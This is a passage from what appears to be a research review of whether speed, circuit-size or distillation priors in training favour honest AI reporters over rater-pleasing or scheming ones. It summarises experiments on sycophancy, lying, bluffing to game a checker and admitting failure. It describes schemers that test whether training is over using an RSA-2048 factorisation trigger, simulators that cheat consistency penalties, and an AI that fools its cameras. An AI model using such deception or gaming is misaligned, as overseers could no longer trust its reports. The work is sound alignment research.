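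Further training can reduce sycophancy without removing the signal. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training, and its sycophancy rate is 3.5 percent, compared with 39 percent for the older model. Yet the two rankings still share 51 of its top 72 heads, compared with 57 in the older model. Pandey then trained Mistral-7B to prefer non-sycophantic answers, which cut its sycophancy rate from 28 to 2 percent. A classifier trained to recognise sycophancy from the model's activations still recognised false statements about as well as before.

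This supports the premise that both policies work out what happened, at least for trivia that the model already knows. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) found similar evidence earlier. According to the summary in *Split Personality Training* (2026), simple classifiers could recover correct answers from a model's activations even when its output was wrong. The premise is less certain when the model has to compute the answer, because a chatbot that agrees with the printed total on an invoice may never have added up the items.

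A comparison by depth is less favourable to honesty. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) examines Llama-3.3-70B as it agrees with users who are right and users who are wrong. A classifier confuses the two kinds of agreement in layers 5 to 20 but separates them almost perfectly in layers 65 to 80. If the shallow layers already favour agreement and only the deep ones represent whether the user is right, a network with fewer layers might still agree with users without distinguishing the two cases. A penalty on depth might then fail to favour honesty. This is only a possibility, because the classifier's success doesn't show when the network uses the distinction.

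### More reasoning, more honesty

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each token, a word or piece of a word, takes another pass through the network, so a longer chain means more computation for that answer. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, counted these tokens on 210 four-option questions. They told three models to play a truth-teller, a liar, or somebody who doesn't care whether an answer is true.

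Telling the truth took 10 percent fewer tokens than lying in Gemma-4-e4b, 51 percent fewer in GPT-OSS-120B and 68 percent fewer in Qwen-3.5-9b. Gemma also skipped its reasoning in 28 percent of truthful runs, compared with 6 percent of lying runs. This is the most direct support for the extra-step argument, and some transcripts appear to show the extra step, with the model identifying the right option, ruling it out because it is playing a liar, and then picking another.

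But a rater-pleasing model has less to do than a liar, since it knows which answer the rater wants and doesn't have to choose among three wrong ones. Morales and colleagues expected the third role, a model that doesn't care about the truth, to take the fewest tokens because it has no need to find the truth. It took about as many as lying in two models and 29 percent more in Qwen. They can't rule out that models spend the extra tokens working out what an unusual role requires, or reconciling it with their training to be honest. This extra computation might disappear in a model with long practice at lying.

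*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) tested how the length of a model's reasoning affects its answers to dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would lose you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model recommends either the honest or the deceptive option. Six models from the Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Olmo-3 families answered either immediately or after 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences of reasoning.

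The models favoured honesty about 80 percent of the time when they answered immediately. Reasoning made honest recommendations more likely, and longer reasoning generally helped more. Reasoning also helped Gemini 3 Flash, but the low, medium and high reasoning levels gave almost the same results. People, by contrast, tend to become less honest in such experiments when they have time to think.

This is a problem for the hope that limiting computation will produce honesty, but it doesn't show that honest recommendations need more computation. When Yuan and colleagues asked another model to predict the recommendation from the reasoning alone, it recognised 97 percent of the chains that would end in honesty, but did no better than chance on those that would end in deception. So the reasoning often doesn't support the answer that follows.

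Rewording the question, sampling a new answer or adding random noise to the activations also changed deceptive answers to honest ones much more often than the reverse. None of these gives the model more time to think. The researchers propose that deceptive answers occupy small, unstable regions of the model's internal space, so almost any disturbance tends to move the model out of them. Reasoning may then work as a long series of disturbances. If so, a model trained to be brief could be just as honest, as long as training made the honest answer its first answer.

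The dilemmas have no rater to please, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about rater-pleasing. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how reasoning affects sycophancy. Six models answered questions directly or after step-by-step reasoning, with a wrong answer suggested by the user or by "a Stanford professor". The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model switched to the suggested answer, counting only questions with objective answers that the model had got right without a suggestion.

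| Model | User's suggestion, direct answer | User's suggestion, with reasoning | Professor's suggestion, direct answer | Professor's suggestion, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 38.3 | 8.2 | 83.9 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 | 25.1 | 50.7 | 18.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9 | 14.5 | 50.4 | 23.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 | 23.9 | 77.3 | 44.2 |
| o3-mini | 5.5 | 1.3 | 21.8 | 11.6 |
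| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 25.1 |

Reasoning helped five of the six models and made Claude 3.5 Sonnet worse. All six date from early 2025 or before, so a newer model might follow either pattern. In most cases, the models deferred to the professor more often than to the user, although Wang and colleagues found that a user's own claim to expertise makes little difference.

When models did give in after reasoning, the text often supported a different answer, or none, and then switched to the suggested one at the end. On questions without a right answer, they tended to list the advantages of the suggested view and leave out its drawbacks. The reasoning was about as long with a suggestion in the prompt as without one. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, likewise reports only a weak correlation between the length of the reasoning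 and sycophantic answers, positive in some conditions and negative in others. If pleasing the user took a substantial extra step in the written reasoning, these comparisons would probably show it.

The bias can still develop while the model reasons. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) describes classifiers that predict from a reasoning model's activations whether it will give in. They were right 55 to 68 percent of the time at the end of the prompt, where guessing would give 50, and 73 to 78 percent of the time at a key sentence later in the reasoning. Feng, Chen and colleagues found that models' internal preference moved towards the truth in some chains of reasoning and away from it in others.

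Constructing a plausible case for a wrong answer may also take skill. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) reports that stronger models followed false hints more often on a set of hard mathematics problems, while GPT-3.5 never did. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 followed them 24 to 32 percent of the time. The paper interprets this to mean that a model needs skill to connect correct working to a false result. That would be a kind of extra step, but it is part of justifying the answer, since copying a hint takes no skill.

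Across these experiments, more computation usually made models more honest. The extra-step argument, read as a claim about existing models, would suggest the opposite. The experiments changed the length of reasoning after training, through the prompt or the settings. A length penalty during training would instead change what the model learns to do with the tokens it has left. It could teach the model to give short honest answers or to agree immediately.

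### When the honest answer needs a certificate

Reinforcement learning can make honesty take more work than bluffing. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models on logic puzzles that give some facts and rules and ask whether a goal follows from them. An answer of "underivable" earns a reward *r* only if the model attaches a full list of everything that does follow (a certificate) and a checking program accepts it. An answer of "derivable" earns a smaller reward *b* even without a proof. When the goal does not follow, the model can therefore try to earn *r* honestly or bluff and earn *b*.

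The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Let *p* be the chance that the checker accepts the model's certificate. In a group of *n* answers with *k* bluffs, the expected advantages over the average are

bluff: ((*n* − *k*)/*n*) × (*b* − *pr*)

honest attempt: (*k*/*n*) × (*pr* − *b*).

For example, with *r* = 1, *b* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.77, a group of two bluffs and six attempts gives each bluff an advantage of about 0.10 and each attempt a disadvantage of about 0.03, so training makes bluffing more common. If *b* were 0.7, attempts would have the advantage instead. So honesty should survive when *pr*/*b* is greater than 1.

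The researchers tested this rule in seven conditions, including finding bugs in Python programs and admitting ignorance on school mathematics. No run with *pr*/*b* above 1 ended with honesty collapsed. Well below 1, honesty collapsed, typically to 3 percent honest answers or fewer. Just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model got better at producing certificates before it stopped attempting them. At a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell in all four runs with the checker, then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent. In a control, the reward for "underivable" was random with the same average, so a better certificate did not increase the expected reward, and honesty collapsed in every run below the threshold.

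Honesty also requires the right reward on the other questions. "Derivable" is the correct answer to half of the puzzles, and training on those pushes the model towards the same answer on the others, where it is a bluff. Runs slightly above the threshold therefore became less honest at first and recovered later. Rewarding the honest verdict too much caused the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, the two models that looked for bugs called only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs correct after training, down from 80 and 74 percent before.

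Training changed the bluffing models' answers much more than their internal representation of which puzzles were derivable. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear classifier to the original model's activations and applied it, unchanged, to ten models whose honesty had collapsed. It scored a randomly chosen derivable puzzle above a randomly chosen underivable one 92 to 99 percent of the time.

The honest verdict and the bluff are each one word, so the extra work in this experiment comes from having to convince the checker. A bluffing model that still tells the puzzles apart may do just as much work to find the truth and skip only the proof. The reward didn't penalize computation, so the runs don't measure whether training favors policies that use less of it. They do show that a modest difference in reward can decide the outcome before any such preference has an effect.

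### Admitting failure when nothing rewards it

A preference for behaviour that takes less effort should be easiest to see where the reward doesn't depend on which behaviour the model chooses. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles in which it had to reach a target number using each of four given numbers once. The reward depended only on success, and admitting failure took more words than saying nothing. The researchers measured how often the model admitted failure when it failed.

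The researchers ran the same training 20 times with different random seeds. The trained models solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles, but the share of their failures that they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 percent. The model had admitted 67.7 percent of its failures before training. The average afterwards was 62.8 percent, with ten runs ending above the starting level and ten below. The runs therefore show no consistent drift away from admitting failure, though they lasted only 300 steps and longer runs gave mixed results. The researchers had also taught the model to admit failure before these runs began.

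Tiny numerical differences changed the outcome. With the seed fixed, the researchers altered only how the computer split each batch of examples, which changes the order of rounding errors. The admission rate then ranged from 19 to 85 percent across six versions. In another test, they restarted training from one saved state at the halfway point, using different random samples, and the final rates ranged from 11 to 88 percent in the most variable case.

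The variation also occurs when the subject isn't failure. A model taught a neutral phrase, "Thanks for the question", with no rule about when to use it, used it in anywhere from none to 90 percent of answers after further training. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. A penalty for drifting from the original model on failed attempts made admissions much more consistent, but at this size it also reduced the share of puzzles solved.

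If training strongly favored shorter outputs, these runs should all have moved in the same direction. Any such preference was too weak to outweigh random variation in a small model over a few hundred steps. A developer who wants a speed preference to select for honesty would probably have to add it to the reward and make it large enough to outweigh that variation.

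## Combining speed with simplicity

Developers who add a speed penalty to training have to choose its size. If the penalty is too small, training favours the policy with the shorter description, which may be the rater-pleasing one. If it is too large, training favours a table of memorised answers, which is fast to run but long to describe. A usable speed prior therefore has to penalise length as well as time. Any prior over programs has to penalise length anyway for its weights to add up to 1.

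Training probably penalizes length already. Colognese, in *Deception I ain't got time for that* (2022), points out that machine learning has a built-in preference for simple functions, so developers can add a speed prior to that preference but can't have a speed prior alone. In pseudocode from Christiano and colleagues, the training loss is the reporter's error plus a penalty multiplied by a weight, with 0.1 as a placeholder for the weight. Developers who penalize both length and time have two weights to set. When the policies fit the data equally well, only the ratio of these weights, the exchange rate between length and time, affects which policy wins.

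### The range in which honesty wins

Here is an illustrative example with invented figures. Three policies fit the training data equally well, and each has the cost

cost = bits + *r* × operations per answer,

where *r* is the exchange rate, in bits per operation. The honest policy has the long dictionary from Christiano's example and the rater-pleasing policy has the short pointer. The lookup table is very long and very fast.

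| Policy | Bits | Operations | Cost at *r* = 0.0001 | Cost at *r* = 0.01 | Cost at *r* = 1 | Cost at *r* = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 10,000 | 1 million | 10,100 | 20,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
| Rater-pleasing | 1,000 | 10 million | 2,000 | 101,000 | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Lookup table | 10 million | 100 | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

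The honest policy is 9,000 bits longer than the rater-pleasing one but saves 9 million operations, so the combined prior favors it when *r* is above 0.001. The prior also favors the honest policy over the lookup table when *r* is below about 10. The honest policy is therefore favored over both alternatives across a ten-thousand-fold range of *r*.

There can also be no exchange rate that selects the honest policy. If honest translation takes 10 million operations, as many as simulating the rater, the honest policy's total is 9,000 bits higher than the rater-pleasing policy's at every *r*. If it takes more, the gap grows with *r*. The general condition comes from the rate at which the rater-pleasing policy and the lookup table tie, which is an *r* of about 1, where both total about 10 million bits. If the honest policy's total is higher than that at the same *r*, the rater-pleasing policy has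 a lower total than the honest one at lower rates, and the table does at higher rates. So in this example, some exchange rate selects honesty only if the honest policy's bits and operations add up to less than about 10 million. A dictionary of more than 9 million bits would fail this test even if translation took only a million operations.

The range also changes when better rivals are available. Suppose, as in the earlier example of routine footage, that a 500-bit rule cuts the rater-pleasing policy's average to 500,000 operations. With the rule, that policy has 1,500 bits and beats the original honest policy on both measures. An honest policy with the same rule has 10,500 bits and 50,000 operations, and it wins when *r* is between 0.02 and about 200. A developer who had chosen a rate of 0.01, well inside the original range, would now get the rater-pleasing policy.

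### What a logarithm does to the speed advantage

In Levin's measure, halving a program's running time offsets one extra bit of length. The honest policy takes a tenth of the rater-pleasing policy's time, which offsets log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, but its description is 9,000 bits longer. Filan and colleagues proposed a prior that divides a program's simplicity weight by its running time. Under that prior, the speed advantage multiplies the odds of honesty by 10, while the longer description divides them by 2 to the power 9,000. Schmidhuber's Speed Prior counts each bit of length twice, which raises the length penalty to 18,000 bits.

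More training questions don't change this, because they multiply both running times by the same number. Levin's measure would rank the honest policy higher only if the rater-pleasing one took more than 2^9,000 times as long, which is longer than any physical computer could run. If the two policies differ in length by thousands of bits, the best-known speed priors rank them almost exactly as a simplicity prior would.

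Developers could multiply the logarithm by a weight. In the example, the prior favors honesty when the weight is between about 2,700 and 750,000. But the weight is itself an exchange rate, and someone still has to choose it.

### Choosing a rate without knowing the answer

A value of *r* that is too high is easier to detect than one that is too low. If *r* is too high and training selects the lookup table, the model does badly on new questions, which an ordinary test set will show. If *r* is too low and training selects the rater-pleasing policy, the model does well on every question whose answer the raters know, so the same test set does not expose the problem.

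This suggests raising the speed penalty until performance on new questions drops, then lowering it slightly. In the example, the procedure would end just below *r* = 10, where the honest policy wins. Colognese similarly suggests keeping the speed prior, even though it favours lookup tables, and testing for generalization during training. But if honest translation took 10 million operations, the procedure would end just below *r* = 1 with the rater-pleasing policy, and the test scores would look the same. The procedure finds the range of *r* where the honest policy wins if that range exists, but the test scores don't show whether it does.

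*Musings on the Speed Prior* raises this as a general objection. Many arguments for speed priors begin with "there exists a speed prior such that", which Hubinger says is hardly comforting to someone who doesn't know how to find that prior. Practical penalties have the same problem. One proposal penalises a network for answering at later layers, but Colognese notes that too small a penalty produces no speed prior and too large a penalty discourages the network from using computation the task requires. A developer could lower the penalty gradually until performance is satisfactory, but would then also have to choose how fast to lower it.

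Hubinger concluded in 2022 that speed is one of many terms that can be added to a simplicity prior to help the direct translator more than the human simulator. He had found none that worked without the simplicity term. None of these terms is a full solution as long as simplicity counts and the translator can be arbitrarily more complex than the simulator. The example above supports this, since no exchange rate works if the dictionary is long enough. But this conclusion is about the worst case. With a 10,000-bit dictionary, a wide range of exchange rates works, and nobody has measured how long a real dictionary would be.

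### Storing a fact or working it out again

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an April 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, addresses how high the exchange rate might be if developers don't tune it. It reduces this to whether the prior penalizes a model less for storing a single fact, which takes bits, or for deriving it again for each task, which takes time. The post is about schemers and compares three imaginary models that search for good actions.

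| Model | What it stores | What it works out for each task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straightforward model | The task's goal | A plan for the task |
| Simple schemer | A very simple goal of its own | That doing the task serves its own goal, what the task's goal is, and a plan |
| Fast schemer | Both goals, and a test of whether training is over | The result of the test, and a plan |

The fast schemer could test for something that no developer can fake during training. The post's example is whether somebody has factorised RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number used as a public challenge. The fast schemer is slightly longer than the straightforward model because it also stores its own goal and the test, and slightly slower because it has to run the test. It therefore loses narrowly at every exchange rate between speed and simplicity.

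The simple schemer is a real competitor. It is shorter than the straightforward model if its own goal, plus the code for planning beyond the current task, takes fewer bits than the task's goal. It is slower because it has to rediscover what its developers want every time. Leaving out some smaller terms that all favour the straightforward model, training selects the straightforward model if

bits to store the task's goal < *r* × operations to rediscover it.

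The post gives this inequality as the condition for the schemer to win, but its formulas imply the reverse. In a hypothetical example where the goal takes 5,000 bits to store and a million operations to rediscover, the straightforward model wins when *r* is above 0.005.

The post argues that storing a fact is usually more efficient than rediscovering it by search, because a search has to consider several wrong candidates as well as the right one. Game-playing programs show this trade-off between storage and search explicitly. A program that searches moves without guidance has a short description but may have to examine a huge number of moves. Adding a network that suggests promising moves makes the program longer but greatly reduces the search. In chess, the post notes, matching a few years of programmers' improvements with the old software would take an exponential increase in computation.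 It also cites a 2021 study by Jones of simple board games, in which a player with twice its opponent's computation won only about two games in three, so longer thinking has diminishing returns.

This evidence is indirect. It shows that good stored heuristics can replace a lot of search, but it doesn't measure how many bits gradient descent gives up to save an operation. The post describes its intuition about this rate as vague and suggests measuring it with current models rather than waiting for much more capable ones. It also raises the possibility that the rate might never settle, because a model's inner search could find a faster search, which finds a faster one still, so that rediscovery takes less and less computation. The post suggests this is unlikely, partly because nothing in nature or human development seems to work that way.

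Several readers objected to the analysis. One rejected the idea that a model contains a general-purpose search into which training can insert any goal. The post's reply was that the argument needs only some minimum amount of machinery for pursuing goals, of whatever kind, and that a goal made of many heuristics would take even more space. Another reader argued that a competent model could work out the task's goal using almost no resources, which would remove the schemer's disadvantage. The reply was that the straightforward model could then do the same instead of storing the goal. The schemer would still have to store its own goal and reason about the wider world, so it would still be longer or slower than the straightforward model.

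#### A training schedule based on thinking time

The post also proposes training a network that passes its input through its layers several times, reusing the same weights, before it answers. Developers start with a small number of passes. If the network performs badly after training, they allow slightly more passes and train further, stopping when it performs well. For any given number of passes, the simplicity preference selects the shortest program that can do the task in that time. A schemer has to do everything the straightforward model does and more, so the straightforward model should be the first to perform well.

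Developers already have a reason to limit the number of passes, because a fixed computation budget covers fewer training examples when each one needs more passes. A budget of 1,000 passes covers 250 examples at four passes each, but only 200 at five.

The schedule works only if each increase is small enough. If one more pass gives both the straightforward model and the simple schemer enough time, the simplicity preference determines which one is selected, and the schemer may be shorter. Colognese adds that the size of each increase depends on the size of the network, since one more pass through a large network is a lot of computation. A smaller network would allow smaller increases, but might be unable to do the task. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* raises similar doubts about the schedule. It argues that "good performance" is a fuzzy threshold that different types of model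 could cross at about the same time, and that the method probably uses too much computation to compete with ordinary training.

The schedule also assumes that a schemer can't store its conclusions from one task to the next, so the post recommends avoiding memory that lasts between tasks. A reader suggested that developers could still limit computation within one long episode, for example by counting thinking time per chess move or per predicted word. That would penalise constant scheming, but a schemer that thinks rarely and stores the result would still avoid most of the extra computation.

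#### Does the argument cover rater-pleasing?

The same inequality applies to the choice between the honest and rater-pleasing policies in the exchange-rate example. The honest policy stores 9,000 more bits, mostly for its dictionary, while the rater-pleasing policy uses 9 million more operations to work out what the rater would say. If storing information generally carries a smaller penalty than rederiving it, the exchange rate is high enough to favor the honest policy.

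However, a high exchange rate favours all stored knowledge, including knowledge about raters. One example is the rule "say yes if the footage shows a diamond", which can be both shorter and faster than the dictionary.

One commenter on the post raised nearly this case. An AI trained to keep diamonds safe learns that its developers judge it through cameras, and fools the cameras when it can. The commenter could not imagine writing down a speed prior that would give reassurance against this. The post's author agreed that the argument doesn't apply to this AI, because the author claims an advantage only over models with a hidden goal. Training taught this AI to please its raters, so it doesn't have to work out each time why it should.

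### Letting circuit size set the rate

A prior on circuit size avoids having to choose an exchange rate between speed and simplicity, because each gate adds to both the circuit's description and its computation. Hubinger regards this prior as the best solution to the tuning problem.

In the example, suppose each operation becomes one gate and the bits of the dictionary are wired into those gates. The honest policy then has 1 million gates and the rater-pleasing policy has 10 million, so circuit size favors the honest policy by 9 million gates without any need to choose *r*.

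Penalizing circuit size also removes the advantage of the rule for routine footage. A program can save time by skipping the simulation on routine questions, but a circuit has to contain the simulation's gates even if only some questions need them, so adding the rule makes the circuit larger. A shortcut reduces circuit size only if it replaces the simulation entirely.

The lookup table is a less certain case. A table of 10 million bits built from the simple selectors described earlier takes about 30 million gates, far more than the honest policy's million. A more efficient table might still use fewer gates than the honest policy, since counting the possible circuits rules out only constructions with fewer than about 250,000. Developers could respond by adding training questions. A patternless table of 100 million bits needs more than 2 million gates however it is built, while the honest policy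 doesn't have to grow. More data thus reduces the need for tuning.

More data doesn't necessarily help against the human simulator. If simulating the rater is easy and the predictor is very large, the simulator still needs fewer gates than the translator, and a developer can't adjust the circuit-size measure to change this. Hubinger said it was unclear why circuit size's particular balance of speed and simplicity would be right for honesty, but he had no strong reason to think it would be wrong.

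### Rewarding a reporter for depending on its predictor

In March 2022, Hubinger and Kate Woolverton tried to improve the odds with the circuit distillation prior, which repairs the strategy of penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. They thought a circuit-size prior was the most promising approach available and found no entry to the Alignment Research Center's contest more compelling.

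The original strategy relies on the translator working only with the predictor it fits, while the human simulator works with many. Christiano and colleagues suggest estimating how specific a reporter is by searching for the smallest alternative predictor with which its answers still look plausible. The reporter's total penalty is then

size of reporter + size of real predictor − size of smallest alternative that works.

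If only the real predictor works, the last two terms cancel, and the penalty depends only on the reporter itself. If a much smaller predictor works, the penalty also includes the difference between those two terms.

The answers have to look plausible across many situations, including in the probabilities they imply for different events. Otherwise the smallest alternative would be a predictor that predicts with certainty that nothing interesting will ever happen, which could satisfy almost any reporter.

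#### Two ways to cheat

The memorising simulator from ARC's report needs few extra bits if the predictor applies a few physical laws to a great many atoms. It also takes little extra computation, because it can check one randomly chosen detail before each answer. A wrong predictor would then eventually cause wrong answers.

Hubinger and Woolverton found a trick that requires less memorisation. The simulator memorises only the predictor's size, and answers with garbage if the predictor is smaller than that. For a predictor with a trillion gates, the size is a 40-bit number. The smallest predictor that works is now exactly as large as the real one, so the simulator avoids the whole penalty. The trick works however complicated the predictor is, so it removes the translator's advantage entirely.

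The Alignment Research Center reviewed a related idea from two contest entries, which would also penalise a reporter if a small change made it work with many predictors. The penalty targets the memorising simulator, which would work with many predictors if its check were deleted. The reviewers answered that the simulator could be scrambled, so that separating the check from the rest would be as hard as learning to simulate humans from scratch. A scrambled simulator could still be simpler than a translator.

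#### The circuit distillation prior

Hubinger and Woolverton's repair is to ask how much the reporter reveals about the predictor, instead of asking how small an alternative can be. Let *M* be the real predictor and *f* a reporter. Their prior is

*p*\*(*f*) = *p*(*f*) × *p*(*M*′ = *M*, given that *f* answers the training questions correctly when it reads *M*′),

where *p* is a circuit-size prior in which each extra gate halves the probability. It applies to reporters that fit the training data and pass a consistency check, and all others get zero. To understand the second factor, imagine drawing predictors *M*′ at random from the circuit prior and keeping only those with which the reporter works. The factor is the share of the remaining probability that belongs to the real predictor. "Distillation" is the usual name for training one network to imitate another, and the factor measures how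 hard it would be to recover *M* given the reporter.

Writing *c*(*X*) for the number of gates in *X*, the cost of a reporter is approximately

*c*\*(*f*) = *c*(*f*) + *c*(*M*) − *c*(smallest *M*′ with which *f* works).

This is only an approximation to the definition, although it looks like the original penalty, and it fails for the size-checking trick. A reporter that accepts every predictor of the right size leaves about 2^*c*(*M*) candidates, and the real one is no likelier than the rest. Specifying it therefore still takes *c*(*M*) bits, the same as without the check. Hubinger and Woolverton keep using the approximation elsewhere, assuming that random extra gates pad every predictor so that a reporter can't measure the predictor's size.

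The translator does almost none of the work of finding answers, so the predictor has to contain them already, in the form that the translator expects. The smallest predictor that works with it is therefore *M* itself. The human simulator gets the footage directly from the training data, and it takes nothing from *M* except the model of the human, *H*. The smallest predictor that works with it is just *H*. Putting these into the formula gives the condition for the translator to win:

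*c*(translator) < *c*(simulator) + *c*(*M* without *H*).

A plain circuit-size prior requires the translator to be smaller than the simulator. The new prior allows the translator to be larger, by up to the size of the predictor excluding its human model. The table shows an invented example, with sizes in millions of gates.

| | Translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gates in the reporter | 1,200 | 500 |
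| Gates in the real predictor | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Gates in the smallest predictor that works | 1,000 | 100 |
| Cost under a plain circuit-size prior | 1,200 | 500 |
| Cost under the circuit distillation prior | 1,200 | 1,400 |

In this example, the translator is larger than the predictor. Hubinger and Woolverton assume this because they think the opposite case is easier. A translator smaller than the predictor could beat the simulator on size alone, provided that the simulator needs about as much computation as the predictor to match the predictor's inferences. This condition is the earlier premise that simulating the rater is hard.

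The consistency check adds a smaller advantage. Where people don't know the answer, a simulator has to invent one that fits its other answers, so it needs a consistent made-up picture of the world as well as a model of the human. Hubinger and Woolverton don't expect this to add much, since the simplest consistent picture need not be the true one.

#### Memorising the predictor under the new prior

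The new prior also defeats the simulator that memorises the predictor. Each gate the simulator checks takes one gate in the reporter and makes the smallest working predictor one gate larger. These effects cancel, and the code that produces garbage makes this simulator slightly worse than an ordinary one. Checking a hash (a scrambled summary) of the predictor has the same two effects for each bit checked.

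Under a description-length penalty, repeated physical laws help the cheat because one short law describes a billion atoms. They don't help in the same way in a circuit, where each atom's calculation has its own gates and the cheat has to check each calculation separately.

A cheat could still win with a checker that confirms the whole predictor by testing a few of its results. If the predictor were random, this would be mathematically impossible, because a few tests cannot determine a large number of random gates. The real predictor isn't random, but Hubinger and Woolverton assume that training found the simplest predictor that fits the data. If a checker had a shorter description than the predictor, then "the smallest circuit that passes this check" would be a simpler description of the predictor than the simplest one, which is a contradiction. A useful checker would therefore need fewer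 gates than the predictor but no shorter a description. They think such a checker is hard to construct but can't rule it out. If it exists, the translator wins when

*c*(translator) < *c*(simulator) + *c*(checker),

which is still easier than the condition under plain circuit size.

The prior also penalises memorised answers. If a reporter stores answers that it could have read from the predictor, it works with smaller predictors and loses the discount. A reporter that ignores the predictor is penalised for the whole predictor. Hubinger and Woolverton therefore suspect that this prior would generalise better than one based on circuit size alone.

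#### When the condition fails

The translator loses if it is larger than the simulator by more than the size of the non-human part of the predictor. In the table's example, a translator of 2,000 million gates would need 600 million more gates than the simulator. This could happen when the predictor is small but hard to translate. Hubinger and Woolverton think this is much less likely with circuit size than with description length, but they don't argue the point in detail.

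The predictor's model of people doesn't help the translator, however large it is. Christiano and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they considered whether a predictor that has to represent people in detail could ever be simple enough to memorise easily. Both reporters describe the human part of the predictor equally well, so that part makes no difference to the comparison. The translator can offset its extra complexity only through the rest of the predictor, which may be small for questions that are mostly about people, such as what a user wants or how a negotiation will end.

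Nobody has a practical way to compute the second factor for a large network. Hubinger and Woolverton leave implementation aside but suggest starting by distilling the predictor with the reporter's help. Christiano and colleagues propose a method for their version in which developers train the alternative predictor alongside the real one and keep it between steps. They warn that a reporter could otherwise lower its penalty by making the search for an alternative too hard to finish. A practical method would have to measure how much the reporter helps at each step of training, instead of comparing finished predictors.

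## Which prior gradient descent approximates

Arguments about program and circuit priors matter for real networks only if training behaves like those priors. Gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights step by step and never compares finished programs. Researchers have variously argued that this process favours simple functions, short programs within a fixed budget, small weights or shallow computations. Others doubt that any such prior can describe the results of training without accounting for the path it takes. Most of the evidence comes from tasks without a rater, so applying it to the honest and rater-pleasing policies requires extrapolation.

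### Simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, looked for a preference for simplicity in networks that read seven bits and output one. There are 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 bits records everything such a network does. They drew the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded the string it produced each time. A function's share of these draws estimates its prior probability. Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so they used a substitute based on Lempel-Ziv compression to measure each function's complexity.

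Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. For a function *f* with complexity *K*(*f*), the probability was at most about

2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*),

where *a* and *b* are constants, so the limit falls exponentially as complexity rises.

Some other property of networks might still explain why they generalise, so the researchers weakened the preference for simple functions. They did this in one type of network by drawing the starting weights from a wider bell curve, which makes complex functions more likely. They trained networks with the stronger and the weaker preference on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. The networks with the weaker preference made many more mistakes when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. A learner with no preference, which picks at random among the 2^64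 functions that fit the training half, did no better than chance.

A modest weakening matters this much because there are so many complex functions. About 2^*K* functions have complexity *K*. If each has a probability of about 2^(−*K*), the two factors cancel, and the network is about equally likely to produce a function of any given complexity. If the probability falls more slowly, the network is more likely to produce complex functions than simple ones. The network with the weaker preference typically learned functions more complex than the target, even though the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function.

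Gradient descent seems to get this preference mostly from the network's design. Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior from the random draws by a measure of how well functions of each complexity fit the data. The product predicted the main trends in what the trained networks learned.

Like Kolmogorov complexity, their measure depends only on a function's answers, not on the time taken to compute them. The honest and rater-pleasing policies give different answers, but an experiment with seven bits can't show which set of answers is simpler.

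Carlsmith prefers to measure simplicity by the number of parameters a network uses for an algorithm. A network that does a job with fewer parameters can use the rest to earn more reward, which could lead training to favour simplicity. But the saving may be tiny. Suppose a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1 percent of its parameters to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters. A competent model needs these concepts whatever its goals are, so only the parameters needed to point to one of them matter for the comparison. Fifty bits can pick out any one of 2^50 concepts, and at one parameter per bit that is a twenty-billionth of the model.

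Carlsmith was comparing schemers with other models, but if the same reasoning holds for "what is true" and "what the rater believes", the two pointers differ by tens of bits, far fewer than the 9,000 in Christiano's example. Christiano gets the larger gap by assuming that the model has no ready concept of truth to point to and must build a dictionary.

### The fixed-computation objection

Nora Belrose, a machine learning researcher, raised a more basic objection to speed and circuit-size priors in an online exchange with Hubinger about whether training is likely to produce schemers. She argued that gradient descent searches over the parameters of one arithmetic circuit, whose structure, size and running time the developers fixed in advance, rather than over programs or circuits of varying lengths. She concluded that Solomonoff induction, speed priors and circuit priors don't apply to neural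 networks, and that researchers should give more attention to the mainstream literature on how networks generalise.

The objection seems right about speed for a single pass through a network. A network that does a billion operations on every input does all of them whether it translates the predictor's result or simulates the rater. It still multiplies by the weights that a policy doesn't need, so gradient descent gets no signal that one policy is faster.

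Hubinger replied that one can easily restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size, that he usually does so, and that his main criticism of Belrose's position did not depend on Solomonoff induction. Belrose didn't see how such a restriction could work and asked for an example. Hubinger had also become less hopeful about some of these priors. He once thought a circuit prior might rule out schemers but no longer did, and he expected more from experiments. Most of his published formal analyses compare the human simulator with the direct translator, a comparison he considers much more tractable.

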